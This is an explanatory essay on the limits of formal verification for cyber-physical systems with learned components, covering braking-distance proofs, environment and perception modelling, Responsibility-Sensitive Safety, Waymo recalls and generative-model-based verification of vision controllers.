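# Why formal verification fails for cyber-physical systems that interact with their environment and use machine learning

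## What a proof of safety must cover

A cyber-physical system, such as a car, aircraft, drone or automatic insulin pump, combines software with a physical device, and each continuously affects the other. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property in every behaviour the model allows. Chip makers use it routinely, and researchers have verified an operating-system kernel (seL4) and a C compiler (CompCert). Cars and drones are harder to verify. A car's safety depends on the road, the weather and other people as much as on its code, and some of the most important parts of that code are now neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by a programmer.

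A car that brakes by itself for pedestrians has a camera that sends images to a neural network. The network estimates whether someone is ahead and how far away they are. A short control program then compares that distance with the car's speed and determines whether to brake. A fraction of a second later, the camera takes another image from a position that depends on how much the car has just braked. This cycle of sensing, deciding and acting is called a closed loop because each action affects what the system senses next.

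Engineers call the physical thing under control the plant (here the car's body, tyres and brakes) and usually describe it with differential equations. *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan) describes the usual industrial practice of building one model for the plant, one for the control software, and one for the environment, which is whatever acts on the system from outside, such as turbulence around an aircraft or the meals a diabetic patient eats. Together the three make up the closed loop, and safety depends on all of them.

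### Safety belongs to the car and the street together

This car must never hit a pedestrian. That requirement is about whether the car's position and the pedestrian's ever coincide, and it doesn't mention the software. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) use almost the same requirement to argue that any check has to cover the system and its environment together.

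Suppose the control program has no bugs and brakes at full force whenever the reported distance falls below a threshold. If a pedestrian is standing in plain view far down a dry road, the car stops in time. Suppose instead that the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when someone steps out from behind a van 20 m ahead. If the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 8 m/s every second, the car covers 10 m at full speed, brakes over the remaining 10 m, and hits the pedestrian at about 15 m/s. The code is identical in both cases, so analysing it alone cannot show whether the car will stop in time.

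A little notation helps, simplified from that of Corso and colleagues:

- M is the system: camera, network, control program, brakes and car.
- E is the environment: everything outside the system that affects whether it is safe, such as the pedestrian, the road surface and the light.
- x is one complete course of disturbances, that is, of everything that can vary without the system's choosing it. In one x the pedestrian turns back after two seconds; in another, glare blinds the camera. X is the set of all the courses that the model allows.
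- ψ is the safety property, a precise statement that a given bad event never happens. Here the bad event is a collision.

Once M and E are fixed, each x produces one history of states, s = f(x), which records where the car and the pedestrian are at every moment. The system is safe if

f(x) satisfies ψ for every x in X.

A single counterexample, an x for which f(x) violates ψ, refutes the claim. Because ψ is a safety property, a finite recording can show the violation. No finite recording could refute "the car eventually arrives", since the car might still arrive later. The proof covers only what someone has included in X. If they leave out pedestrians who run, the proof will not cover them, however good the mathematics is.

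### Proofs and tests

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to be checked. The output is yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no.

Model checking explores all the states and transitions of a model, handling states in groups where it can. It needs little human help and suits systems such as the switching logic of a braking controller, which has only a few modes, but it slows down as the number of states grows. Theorem proving derives the property from the model's equations by rules of logic, and software checks each step. A person often has to supply the central idea, typically an invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start and that every step of the system preserves. But the result can hold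 for infinitely many states and for unlimited time.

Reachability analysis computes the reachable set, all the states the system can reach from given starting states within a given time, and checks whether any of them is a collision. For the braking car, this set is a spreading band of possible positions and speeds. Tools can seldom compute it exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a larger set that contains every reachable state and some that never occur. If the larger set contains no collision, neither does the true one, but if it does contain a collision, that state may be one that never occurs, so the analysis can't determine whether the car could actually collide.

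A method is sound if it never reports that a system is safe when the system's model allows a violation. This definition is deliberately one-sided. A sound method can still raise false alarms or finish without an answer, and both happen often in practice.

A test picks one x and observes one f(x), on the real car or in a simulator. Passing it settles only that case, so testing is not sound however many tests the car passes. But a test on a real road has the large advantage of needing no model, because the car and its surroundings are real. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that testing covers only the scenarios someone tried, while a proof covers every execution of the model but leaves open whether the model is realistic. A simulator test has both weaknesses to some degree, since it covers only one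 case and runs on a model instead of the car.

Testing can miss many failures even in a tiny controller. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) trained a neural network with two layers of 16 neurons to follow another car in a simulator. The network completed 1,000 trial runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash. When they checked the network against a condition they had proved sufficient for safe following, the checking tool found 11,059 regions of inputs in which the network's choice broke the condition. Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary simulated traffic and 8,713 with the car in front braking hard.

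### A small proof about the braking car

Put the car on a straight road at speed v, with a pedestrian standing still at distance d. The control program makes a decision at least once every t seconds, where t includes the delays of the sensor, the computer and the brakes. Full braking slows the car at a rate b. The program follows one rule: carry on at speed v only if

d > vt + v²/(2b),

and otherwise brake until the car stops.

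The right-hand side is the stopping distance. The car covers vt before it can react. It then takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b). At 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 m + 25 m = 35 m.

To prove that the rule prevents a collision, we use the invariant d > v²/(2b), which means that the gap is always longer than the braking distance. We assume that it holds at the start and consider two cases.

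1. The rule lets the car carry on. Then d was greater than vt + v²/(2b). Before the next decision the car travels at most vt, so the remaining gap is still greater than v²/(2b).
2. The rule makes the car brake. Each metre travelled takes one metre off the gap. It also takes exactly one metre off the braking distance, because braking over a distance z reduces v² by 2bz. The inequality survives.

The invariant therefore holds from each decision to the next, for as long as the car drives. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, d never reaches zero, and the car never hits the pedestrian.

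Those few lines cover every speed, every reaction time and every braking rate at once, over trips of any length. Mitsch and colleagues proved a more general version with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. Their robot can steer along curves, and it can accelerate at a rate A before its next decision, so the distance it needs grows to

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(At²/2 + vt).

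With A at zero this is the formula above. With A at 2 m/s², the car in the example needs 37.8 m.

### What the 35 metres take for granted

The proof assumed the braking rate b. On a road slippery enough to halve it, the stopping distance is 60 m, and a car that reacts at 35 m hits the pedestrian at 14 m/s. Prebet and colleagues partly address this by proving safety for any braking force above a stated minimum, but someone still has to supply a correct minimum.

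Even the assumption that a brake command slows the car can be wrong. Prebet and colleagues worked from a written specification in which braking always slowed the car. But in the accompanying simulator's default settings, "brake" only lowered the car's target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by lowering its target to 15 m/s and speeding up. Their proof was correct, but they had to change the simulator's settings before it applied there.

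The calculation so far assumes that the pedestrian stands still. If the pedestrian may walk towards the car at up to 1.5 m/s, they can close another 4.5 m during the three seconds the car needs to stop, so the safe gap grows to 39.5 m. Mitsch and colleagues prove a result of this kind for robots and obstacles with a known top speed, but the guarantee is weaker because a robot cannot stop a moving obstacle from running into it. They call this guarantee passive safety, which means that if there is contact, the robot was standing still when it happened. A stronger guarantee, such as that the robot also leaves others enough room to stop, requires assumptions about how quickly the others react and how hard they can brake.

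The proof does not cover the pedestrian who steps out from behind the van, because the invariant is false at the moment they appear. Some exclusion like this is unavoidable. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gives the example of a car boxed in by traffic on all sides, which can do nothing to guarantee that the others won't drive into it. The paper concludes that a proof should show that the car never causes an accident and that it allows for reasonable mistakes by others. This is achievable, unlike "never hits anyone", but some of the difficulty remains in defining "causes" and "reasonable" mathematically.

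The proof's largest and least visible assumption is that d is the true distance to the pedestrian, when the control program has only the neural network's estimate. The proof does not include the network, so everything the car learned from data is covered only by this assumption. If the network fails to detect the pedestrian for one second, the car uses up 20 of its 35 metres before the rule applies.

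Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the general relation as an implication. In words:

(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold for this car on this street) ⇒ (this car on this street has the property).

A theorem prover can establish the first part. The second is a claim about the world, and engineers can only check it if someone has written it down. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions. Of the labels they attached to these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception combined. The second figure is probably slightly low, since some papers include perception in a larger abstract model. But assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of those behind safety guarantees than of those behind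 performance guarantees, the opposite of what we would expect from the braking car.

### What a proof of the whole car would need

First, a proof of safety needs a true model, meaning one that must allow every behaviour possible for the real car and the real street. It can also allow behaviours that never happen in reality, since these only cause false alarms. In the small proof, a true model was easy to build because the street contained only a single motionless point.

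Second, each part of the car needs a stated property, so that a proof can combine these properties into a guarantee about the whole car. The property is usually written as a contract, which states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions about its inputs hold. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) write contracts for an emergency braking system that watches the car in front. Perception must report the distance to within a given error, control must brake fully when that distance is below a danger threshold, and full braking must reduce the speed by a given amount. If all three hold, a proof can combine them into a guarantee of no collision. The control contract may be provable because it doesn't depend on the environment, and engineers can measure braking separately. For perception, Vin and colleagues suppose a radar and a laser sensor whose makers guarantee their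 accuracy under stated conditions, plus a learned camera system with no guarantee. The pedestrian-detecting car has only the camera system. Seshia and colleagues ask how one would even specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects.

Third, the computation has to be feasible. The small proof covered infinitely many behaviours with two cases of algebra because the controller was a single inequality. A neural network cannot be checked so easily. Prebet and colleagues needed 1.9 hours of computation to list the violations for their 32-neuron network, which received positions and speeds as plain numbers, and they note that the effort grows exponentially with the size of the network. A network that takes camera images as input can have millions of parameters.

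## Why the environment cannot be modelled exactly

A proof of the whole car needs a true model. Call the set of histories that the model allows H, and let W be the set of histories that the real car on the real street could produce. The model is true if

W ⊆ H,

which means that the model allows everything the street does.

Histories in H that never happen, such as a pedestrian walking at 40 m/s, cause false alarms and can also force the car to drive more cautiously than necessary.

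Nobody has a complete description of the environment W, so engineers have to rely on measurement, observation and argument. They know physical quantities, such as the grip of the road, only within ranges. No equation determines what pedestrians and other drivers do. Some conditions are also missing from the model because nobody listed them.

### The grip of the road

At 20 m/s, with half a second to react, the distance the braking car needs depends heavily on how well its tyres grip:

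| Road | Braking rate | Stopping distance | Impact speed if the car reacts at 35 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 m/s² | 35 m | no impact |
| Wet | 4 m/s² | 60 m | 14 m/s |
| Icy | 2 m/s² | 110 m | 17 m/s |

A proof that assumes braking at 8 m/s² gives a gap of 35 m, and its conclusion is false on the wet road. The usual fix is to assume a range instead of a single value. If we assume that full braking slows the car by at least 2 m/s², the proof covers all three roads, and the algebra barely changes because the lowest rate is always the worst case. But the control program then has to keep 110 m clear even on a dry road, because the model does not distinguish between road surfaces.

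Such a car is of little use in town. If someone is crossing 20 m ahead, which is normal on a busy street, the icy-road rule limits the car to 8 m/s (29 km/h), while the dry-road rule would allow 14 m/s (50 km/h). Widening the range of possible braking decelerations lowers the limit further. At 0.5 m/s² the stopping distance is 410 m, and it grows without bound as the lower end of the range approaches zero.

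One compromise is to let the required gap between cars depend on the weather. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest different braking parameters for wet roads, ice and snow. The guarantee then holds only if the car correctly recognises the road surface. It can measure grip directly by braking hard, but if it first detects ice this way with 35 m to go, it cannot stop in time.

Engineers can model the road's grip as a probability distribution. A proof then shows that failure has a probability below p, rather than that it never happens, and this bound is only reliable if the distribution is accurate. A distribution measured over a year in Phoenix would be wrong for Minneapolis in January. An icy morning also exposes every car in a city to the rare case at once.

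Recorded behaviour can partly check an assumed range. Suppose engineers record 1,000 hard stops and the car decelerates at 4 m/s² or more in all of them. If 0.3% of stops fell below that rate, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 would be only about 5% (0.997 to the power of 1,000). The true share is therefore probably under 0.3%, at least for the mix of roads and weather in the recordings, but a proof that assumes a minimum of 4 m/s² is valid only if the share is zero.

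### Obstacles that can do anything below a top speed

A cautious modeller assumes as little as possible about people. In their proofs for ground robots, Mitsch and colleagues let an obstacle move in any way, as long as it moves continuously and never exceeds a known top speed V. Their modelling language has an instruction that gives a variable an arbitrary value, and a safety theorem must hold for every such value. Before the robot can accelerate, the model places an obstacle at an arbitrary point and permits the acceleration only if that point is far enough away. A proof for one arbitrary obstacle therefore covers the nearest one in a crowd of any size.

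They are pessimistic about the robot too, using its weakest braking and its longest delay. What the robot can guarantee then depends on what the proof assumes about everyone else:

| Guarantee | What the robot ensures | What the proof assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle | They never move |
| Passive safety | It never touches an obstacle while it is moving | A known top speed |
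| Passive friendly safety | It also stops only where obstacles still have room to stop | A known top speed, weakest braking and longest reaction time |
| Passive orientation safety | As for passive safety, except for obstacles it could not see while it stayed within the area it could observe | A known top speed |

Passive safety alone would allow a robot to stop suddenly in the path of a lorry. Passive friendly safety prevents this by requiring a gap of more than V²/(2c) + rV, where V is the obstacle's maximum speed, c its weakest braking and r its longest reaction time. For traffic that moves at up to 20 m/s, reacts within a second and brakes at 8 m/s², the gap is 45 m. A driver who is looking at a phone and takes two seconds to react needs 65 m, so the guarantee does not cover that driver.

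Assuming so little about people makes the car very cautious. The braking car needed 39.5 m when a pedestrian could walk towards it at 1.5 m/s. If V is raised to 6 m/s to cover someone running, the distance grows to 53 m, and on ice, where the car takes 10.5 seconds to stop, it grows to 173 m. Because V limits only speed, the model also allows for a person walking away along the pavement to turn round and sprint into the road, so the car has to slow down for them as well.

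Mitsch and colleagues anticipated the worry that a provably safe robot might never get anywhere, so they also proved that, under stated circumstances, their robots can reach a goal and pass through intersections. Such a theorem shows that at least one successful run exists. This is a useful check against a rule that is safe only because the robot never moves, but it is much weaker than showing that a car would cross a busy town at a reasonable speed.

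*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) lists three assumptions behind proofs like these that do not hold in real autonomous systems. The proofs assume that the designer starts with a complete model of what every other agent might do, an accurate model of how each action changes positions and speeds, and a symbolic description of the world, such as the coordinates of each obstacle. The objection about other agents seems the weakest of the three against the ground-robot proofs, because they allow other agents any continuous motion at speeds below V. That is about as complete as a model of behaviour can be, but it makes the robot more cautious.

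The other two are harder to answer. The safe distance comes from solving the equations of motion, so if the equations are wrong, the distance is wrong too. Mitsch and colleagues allow for bounded errors in measured positions, but this doesn't cover an obstacle that the sensors miss completely, because it has no measured position.

### What one driver may expect of another

Human drivers rely on others to behave reasonably, rather than keeping a distance that would be safe whatever anyone else did. Tort law imposes a matching duty of care, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues formalised one interpretation of this duty as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of five rules of thumb. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or take right of way that others haven't given. They should also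 be careful where visibility is poor and avoid any accident they can without causing another.

The rule about the car in front shows how the method works. Suppose a car at speed v follows another at speed w. During its response time t it may accelerate at up to A, and after that it brakes at a rate of at least b. The car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. The safe gap is

vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

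or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance that Mitsch and colleagues require for a stationary obstacle, arranged differently. The last term subtracts the braking distance of the car in front, because that car can't stop on the spot.

If the gap falls below this distance, the situation counts as dangerous. The following car then has t seconds to respond, after which it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the situation is dangerous. The proof is by induction over these dangerous episodes. Each begins with exactly the safe gap, which is just long enough for the required response, so each ends without a collision.

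The rules also consider only one pair of cars at a time. Each nearby car sets an upper limit on how much our car may accelerate, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would no longer work if a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind. The car might then have to accelerate and brake at the same moment, and the proof would have to consider all the vehicles together.

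The subtraction greatly increases the number of cars a lane can carry. For the car in the earlier example, with v = 20 m/s, t = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s² and b = 8 m/s², the first three terms come to 37.8 m. If the car in front is also travelling at 20 m/s and never brakes harder than 10 m/s², the subtraction reduces the safe gap to 17.8 m. With cars 5 m long, a lane would carry about 3,200 cars an hour at the shorter gap and 1,700 at the longer one.

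The proof assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than B, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a following car has no way of knowing the true limit. A higher B makes the assumption true more often but the driving more defensive, and with an infinite B the car treats everything ahead as stationary. The proof fails whenever the car in front brakes harder than B. Suppose that car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once. A car following 17.8 m behind at a steady 20 m/s obeys the rule but still hits the car in front at about 17 m/s.

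*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proposes that regulators should set the parameters of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), including B, the hardest braking assumed of the car in front. I think this is the most important step in RSS, because the proof then depends on how hard other drivers may expect that car to brake, which is a convention a regulator can settle, rather than on how hard it can physically brake.

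Relying on assumptions about other road users weakens the conclusion. In the crash with the lorry, the following car is blameless, but its passengers are still in a collision. There would be no accidents only if every road user kept to the assumptions, a condition that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves call utopia.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects instead that RSS describes motion with equations but never states its rules in a formal logic, so nobody can systematically derive what they imply. It proposes a logic of obligations and permissions for this purpose. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers the objection by expressing a version of RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and giving a computer-checked proof that cars do not collide along the direction of travel. Neither the logic nor the proof makes B any truer. A study cited in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022)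 calibrated RSS on recordings of ordinary driving, but these show how hard drivers usually brake, and the proof needs a limit that nobody exceeds.

### Probabilities and learned models of people

A probabilistic model can use the fact that most pedestrians on a pavement stay there, which a worst-case model ignores. But nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so Seshia and colleagues recommend carrying the uncertainty through the whole calculation. One way to do this is with a convex Markov decision process, which models a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities known only to lie within given sets.

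Suppose each pedestrian waiting at the kerb steps out with a probability between 0.1% and 0.3%. If they act independently, the probability that at least one of 100 pedestrians steps out is between 10% and 26%. A verifier would use the worst case, 26%. But children chasing a ball together do not act independently, so the true probability can fall outside this range.

Another option is to learn the model from data. Inverse reinforcement learning uses observations of people's behaviour to infer a reward function, a numerical score that the behaviour appears to maximise. Seshia and colleagues warn that its accuracy depends on the amount and quality of the data and on the features a designer chose by hand. If those features include a pedestrian's speed and position but not whether they are looking at a phone, more data of the same kind won't distinguish pedestrians who are looking at a phone from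 those who aren't.

People also react to the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator that predicts accidents well for one driving program may fail for another, because the new program might do something odd that confuses human drivers. A learned model of pedestrians has the same problem, because pedestrians behave differently whenever engineers change how the car drives.

Fulton and colleagues tried learning the physical side of the model in the Atari game *Road Runner*. They gave a program its list of possible actions and let it learn what each one did. The resulting safety constraints were far better than those derived from assumptions made in advance. The researchers call the experiments exploratory. A video game is also a favourable setting, because its rules are fixed and crashes cause no real damage.

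Comparing a system's behaviour with the model can expose some modelling errors. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its formal model and uses them to measure how closely simulated cars match the model. Any disagreement shows that the model is wrong somewhere, but the check covers only the runs tested. These runs also come from a simulator, which is itself a model, rather than from real cars.

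### Conditions missing from the list

Ranges and probabilities both require a list of the things that vary. Seshia and colleagues argue that this is the main difference between cars and the systems that formal verification has handled well. A device driver, the program through which a computer controls a piece of hardware, has a well-defined interface. Engineers know what form its inputs can take, so they can let the model produce any input of that form, even without knowing which inputs will arrive. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables. Even if engineers knew them all, letting them vary freely would probably produce so many false alarms that the verification would be useless.

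One proposal, introspective environment modelling, starts from the system rather than its environment. Engineers look for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the safety property and that the car can check as it drives. Ideally these are the weakest sufficient assumptions, though engineers may have to accept stronger ones that are easier to check.

The braking proof doesn't need to mention rain, oil or wet leaves, because they matter only through the braking rate, b. A low enough limit on b covers all three, even if nobody thought of them. The proof fails when a condition acts through something the model leaves out. For example, deep water can lift a car off the road, and then no value of b describes its motion. Seshia and colleagues reported in 2017 that they could extract checkable assumptions in simple cases, but that practical use needed more research.

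### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 3,791 vehicles in 2026 because of how they responded to flooded roads, a condition that most people would have thought to list. Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), says that on 20 April an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but wrongly drove on at reduced speed.

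In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo lists 13 events in which its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributes the May events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

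*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from later recall documents that the problem came back in the autumn, with eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. A rolling roadblock closes a freeway without cones, so a model that defines closures by cones and signs would leave it out.

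A second recall in November concerned an officer directing traffic by hand. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Waymo car stopped at the officer's signal in May, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. The software had not retained the order to stop, so when the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle.

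These events are rare, and Waymo told Reuters that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries (*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, The Straits Times). An accident rate can stay low despite a few such events, but even one would contradict a proof that the cars never enter a closed lane.

Waymo's interim remedy for flooding was to narrow the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. It used weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. In terms of W ⊆ H, this removes histories from W instead of adding them to H, which is often much easier. But it works only if someone can predict where the excluded conditions will occur. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo narrowed the domain for closed freeway lanes on 6 November, and that three more cars entered a closed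 lane three days later. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways on 11 November.

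## Why a camera's view cannot be specified

The small braking proof assumed the distance to the pedestrian was known, so a proof of the whole car must also cover how the camera and network turn the street scene into a distance estimate. Even a tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The safety property is about pedestrians and metres, and nobody has a formula for which lists of numbers show a pedestrian 20 m ahead.

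Any attempt to write a formula for recognizing a pedestrian in a camera image soon misses cases such as people in wheelchairs, people under umbrellas and people half hidden by a van. If an engineer did find a correct formula, the car could use it directly and wouldn't need the network. Engineers train a network for this task because they can't write the rule down, so they also have no exact specification to verify it against.

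Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying only the behaviour of the whole car, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object, without an exact specification for the network. This property can be stated because it doesn't mention pixels. But proving it still requires working out what the network will output when a pedestrian is present. That depends on which images the camera could take, and we have no model of the camera that defines them.

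In their *Road Runner* experiments, Fulton and colleagues located the car and the coyote by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them, but no such set of pictures exists for everything on a street. For real vision systems, they suggest proving partial properties instead, such as object permanence (things don't vanish from one moment to the next). That would catch a network that loses a pedestrian halfway across the road, but not one that never detects the pedestrian.

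### Small changes to known images

Most proofs about image networks concern robustness. A researcher takes a photograph with a known label and tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark in which ε is 1/255 of the brightness range, so each of an image's 3,072 values can stay the same or move one step up or down. That allows up to 3^3072 images, or about 10^1466, far more than anyone could test.

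All of those images look the same to a person, though. Suppose the pedestrian wears a dark coat in front of a pale wall and shifts sideways by one pixel. A pixel at the edge of the coat might change from 40 to 200, which is 160 times the change that the proof allows. The proof therefore doesn't cover the same person half a step to the left, let alone another person in the rain. The two networks in that benchmark also classify only 60% and 62% of unaltered test images correctly, so a network that is provably robust around one photograph can still misclassify another.

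### From the street to the image

To follow the braking car around its loop, a verifier has to compute each step from the one before. The network and the control program are known exactly, and the equations of motion give the car's next state. Only the step from the street to the image has no formula. Write it as

image = cam(q, z),

where q is the state (here distance and speed) and z is everything else that affects the picture, such as the light, the pedestrian's clothes and dirt on the lens. A proof has to replace cam with some function g that a verifier can analyse, and let z range over a set Z. For the substitute to be a true model, every image that the real camera could take in state q must be among the images g(q, z) for z in Z.

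*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2026) combines the controller, the estimator and this observation function into one system that existing reachability tools can handle, but someone still has to supply the function.

Geometry can specify part of a camera's view, because a range of possible positions for an object gives a range of possible outlines in the image. In the simplest camera model, an object of height y at distance d appears fy/d pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a person 1.7 m tall appears 85 pixels tall at 20 m and 49 at 35 m. If the person could be anywhere from 34 to 36 m away, their height in the image is between 47 and 50 pixels.

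*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) extends this to the full control loop. It bounds how each object's movement can change each pixel, layers the objects into an image with bounded pixel values, and passes those bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. This suits a simulated pendulum made of a few plain shapes. On a street, geometry determines roughly where the pedestrian's outline falls but not the colours inside it, which also affect the network's output.

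### An aircraft that steers by camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, argue that an exact geometric map often doesn't exist in complicated real scenes, and they train a network to produce the images instead. Their system is a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s along a runway in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, with a camera on its right wing. Two numbers describe its state: its distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, the angle between its heading and the runway. A neural network estimates both from the image, and a simple rule turns the estimates into a steering angle φ:

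φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The aircraft then moves according to

p ← p + vΔt sin θ,

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where v is the speed, Δt the time step and L = 5 m the distance between the front and back wheels. The researchers wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 m either side of the centreline, and that it moves towards the middle.

The steering network receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. The original frames were 200 by 360 pixels in colour, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). Even the small image has 128 values, and splitting the range of each value in two would give 2^128 combinations, about 3 × 10^38. Almost none of them would look anything like a runway, and nobody can write down which ones would.

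So Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces an image from p, θ and two extra numbers called latent variables, and the other network learns to distinguish the generator's images from the simulator's. The latent variables account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a painted dash of the centreline is in view. The training data were 10,000 simulator images from a single 200 m stretch of runway, with p between −11 and 11 m and θ between −30 and 30 degrees.

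Most verification tools couldn't handle the first generator, so the researchers trained a simpler one, with four layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it. They then connected the new generator's output to the steering network's input. The combined network has four inputs (p, θ and the two latent variables) instead of 128.

1. Divide the range of p and the range of θ into 128 parts each, which gives 16,384 cells.
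2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angles that the combined network can produce, for any state in the cell and any latent values between −0.8 and 0.8.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could be in one time step later.
4. Mark all cells off the runway as failures, then work backwards and mark every cell from which a marked cell is reachable.

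An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway. These cells include every position on the runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The marked cells on the runway are near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn back. The second property also held. From anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centreline and stays there.

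The theorem covers every image the generator can produce, in any order, but a camera image almost never matches one of these exactly. To estimate the gap, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make, on a scale where changing one pixel from black to white counts as 1. The training images came from a flight simulator rather than a real camera. The distance is useful for comparing generators, but a short distance doesn't bound the steering angle on the training image itself. It also doesn't account for a wet runway or another time of day, which the researchers left to future work.

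One rejected generator had learned to produce only views from between the painted dashes. A proof using it could be just as correct mathematically, but it would apply to a runway on which the aircraft never passes a dash.

### A braking car with a camera

The existing proof closest to the braking car example is in Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. A simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another sets the braking force from that estimate and the car's true speed. The verifier divides the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and tries to prove for each cell that the car stops in time.

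| Substitute for the camera | Verified by | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale generator | *Scalable Surrogate Verification* | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| The same generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour image model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Some of the crashes were unavoidable. Full braking in this model decelerates the car at 7.93 m/s², and from about 32% of the starting states the car would hit the obstacle even if it braked fully from the first moment. Nearly all the undecided cells in the last row had not yet been analysed.

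In older image generators, the latent variables have no physical meaning, so a theorem about values between −0.8 and 0.8 can't be translated into conditions on a road. Akinwande and colleagues replaced these variables with a single physical quantity, the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. Their theorem allows the sun to jump to any height between one image and the next, which can cause false alarms but can't cause a real failure to be missed. A reader can therefore tell that the proof covers changes in the sun's height but not rain, fog or dirt on the lens.

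The model's images are still far from the simulator's. On frames kept out of training, the typical pixel error was 0.118 of the brightness range, or about 30 steps out of 255, even when the researchers gave the model the correct sun height. A proof that the car also brakes correctly for every image within that distance of a generated one could in principle close the gap, but the robustness benchmark described above allows a change of only one step. The researchers acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces. They trained and tested it on frames from one simulated town, and for the colour result they swapped the original distance-estimating network for one that is easier to verify.

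### Rendering a scene from photographs

Neural rendering produces better pictures. It reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from photographs and then draws it from any viewpoint. One popular method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as hundreds of thousands of soft, coloured blobs. To colour one pixel, the renderer converts each blob to the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the image, calculates how strongly it covers that pixel, and blends the colours from front to back.

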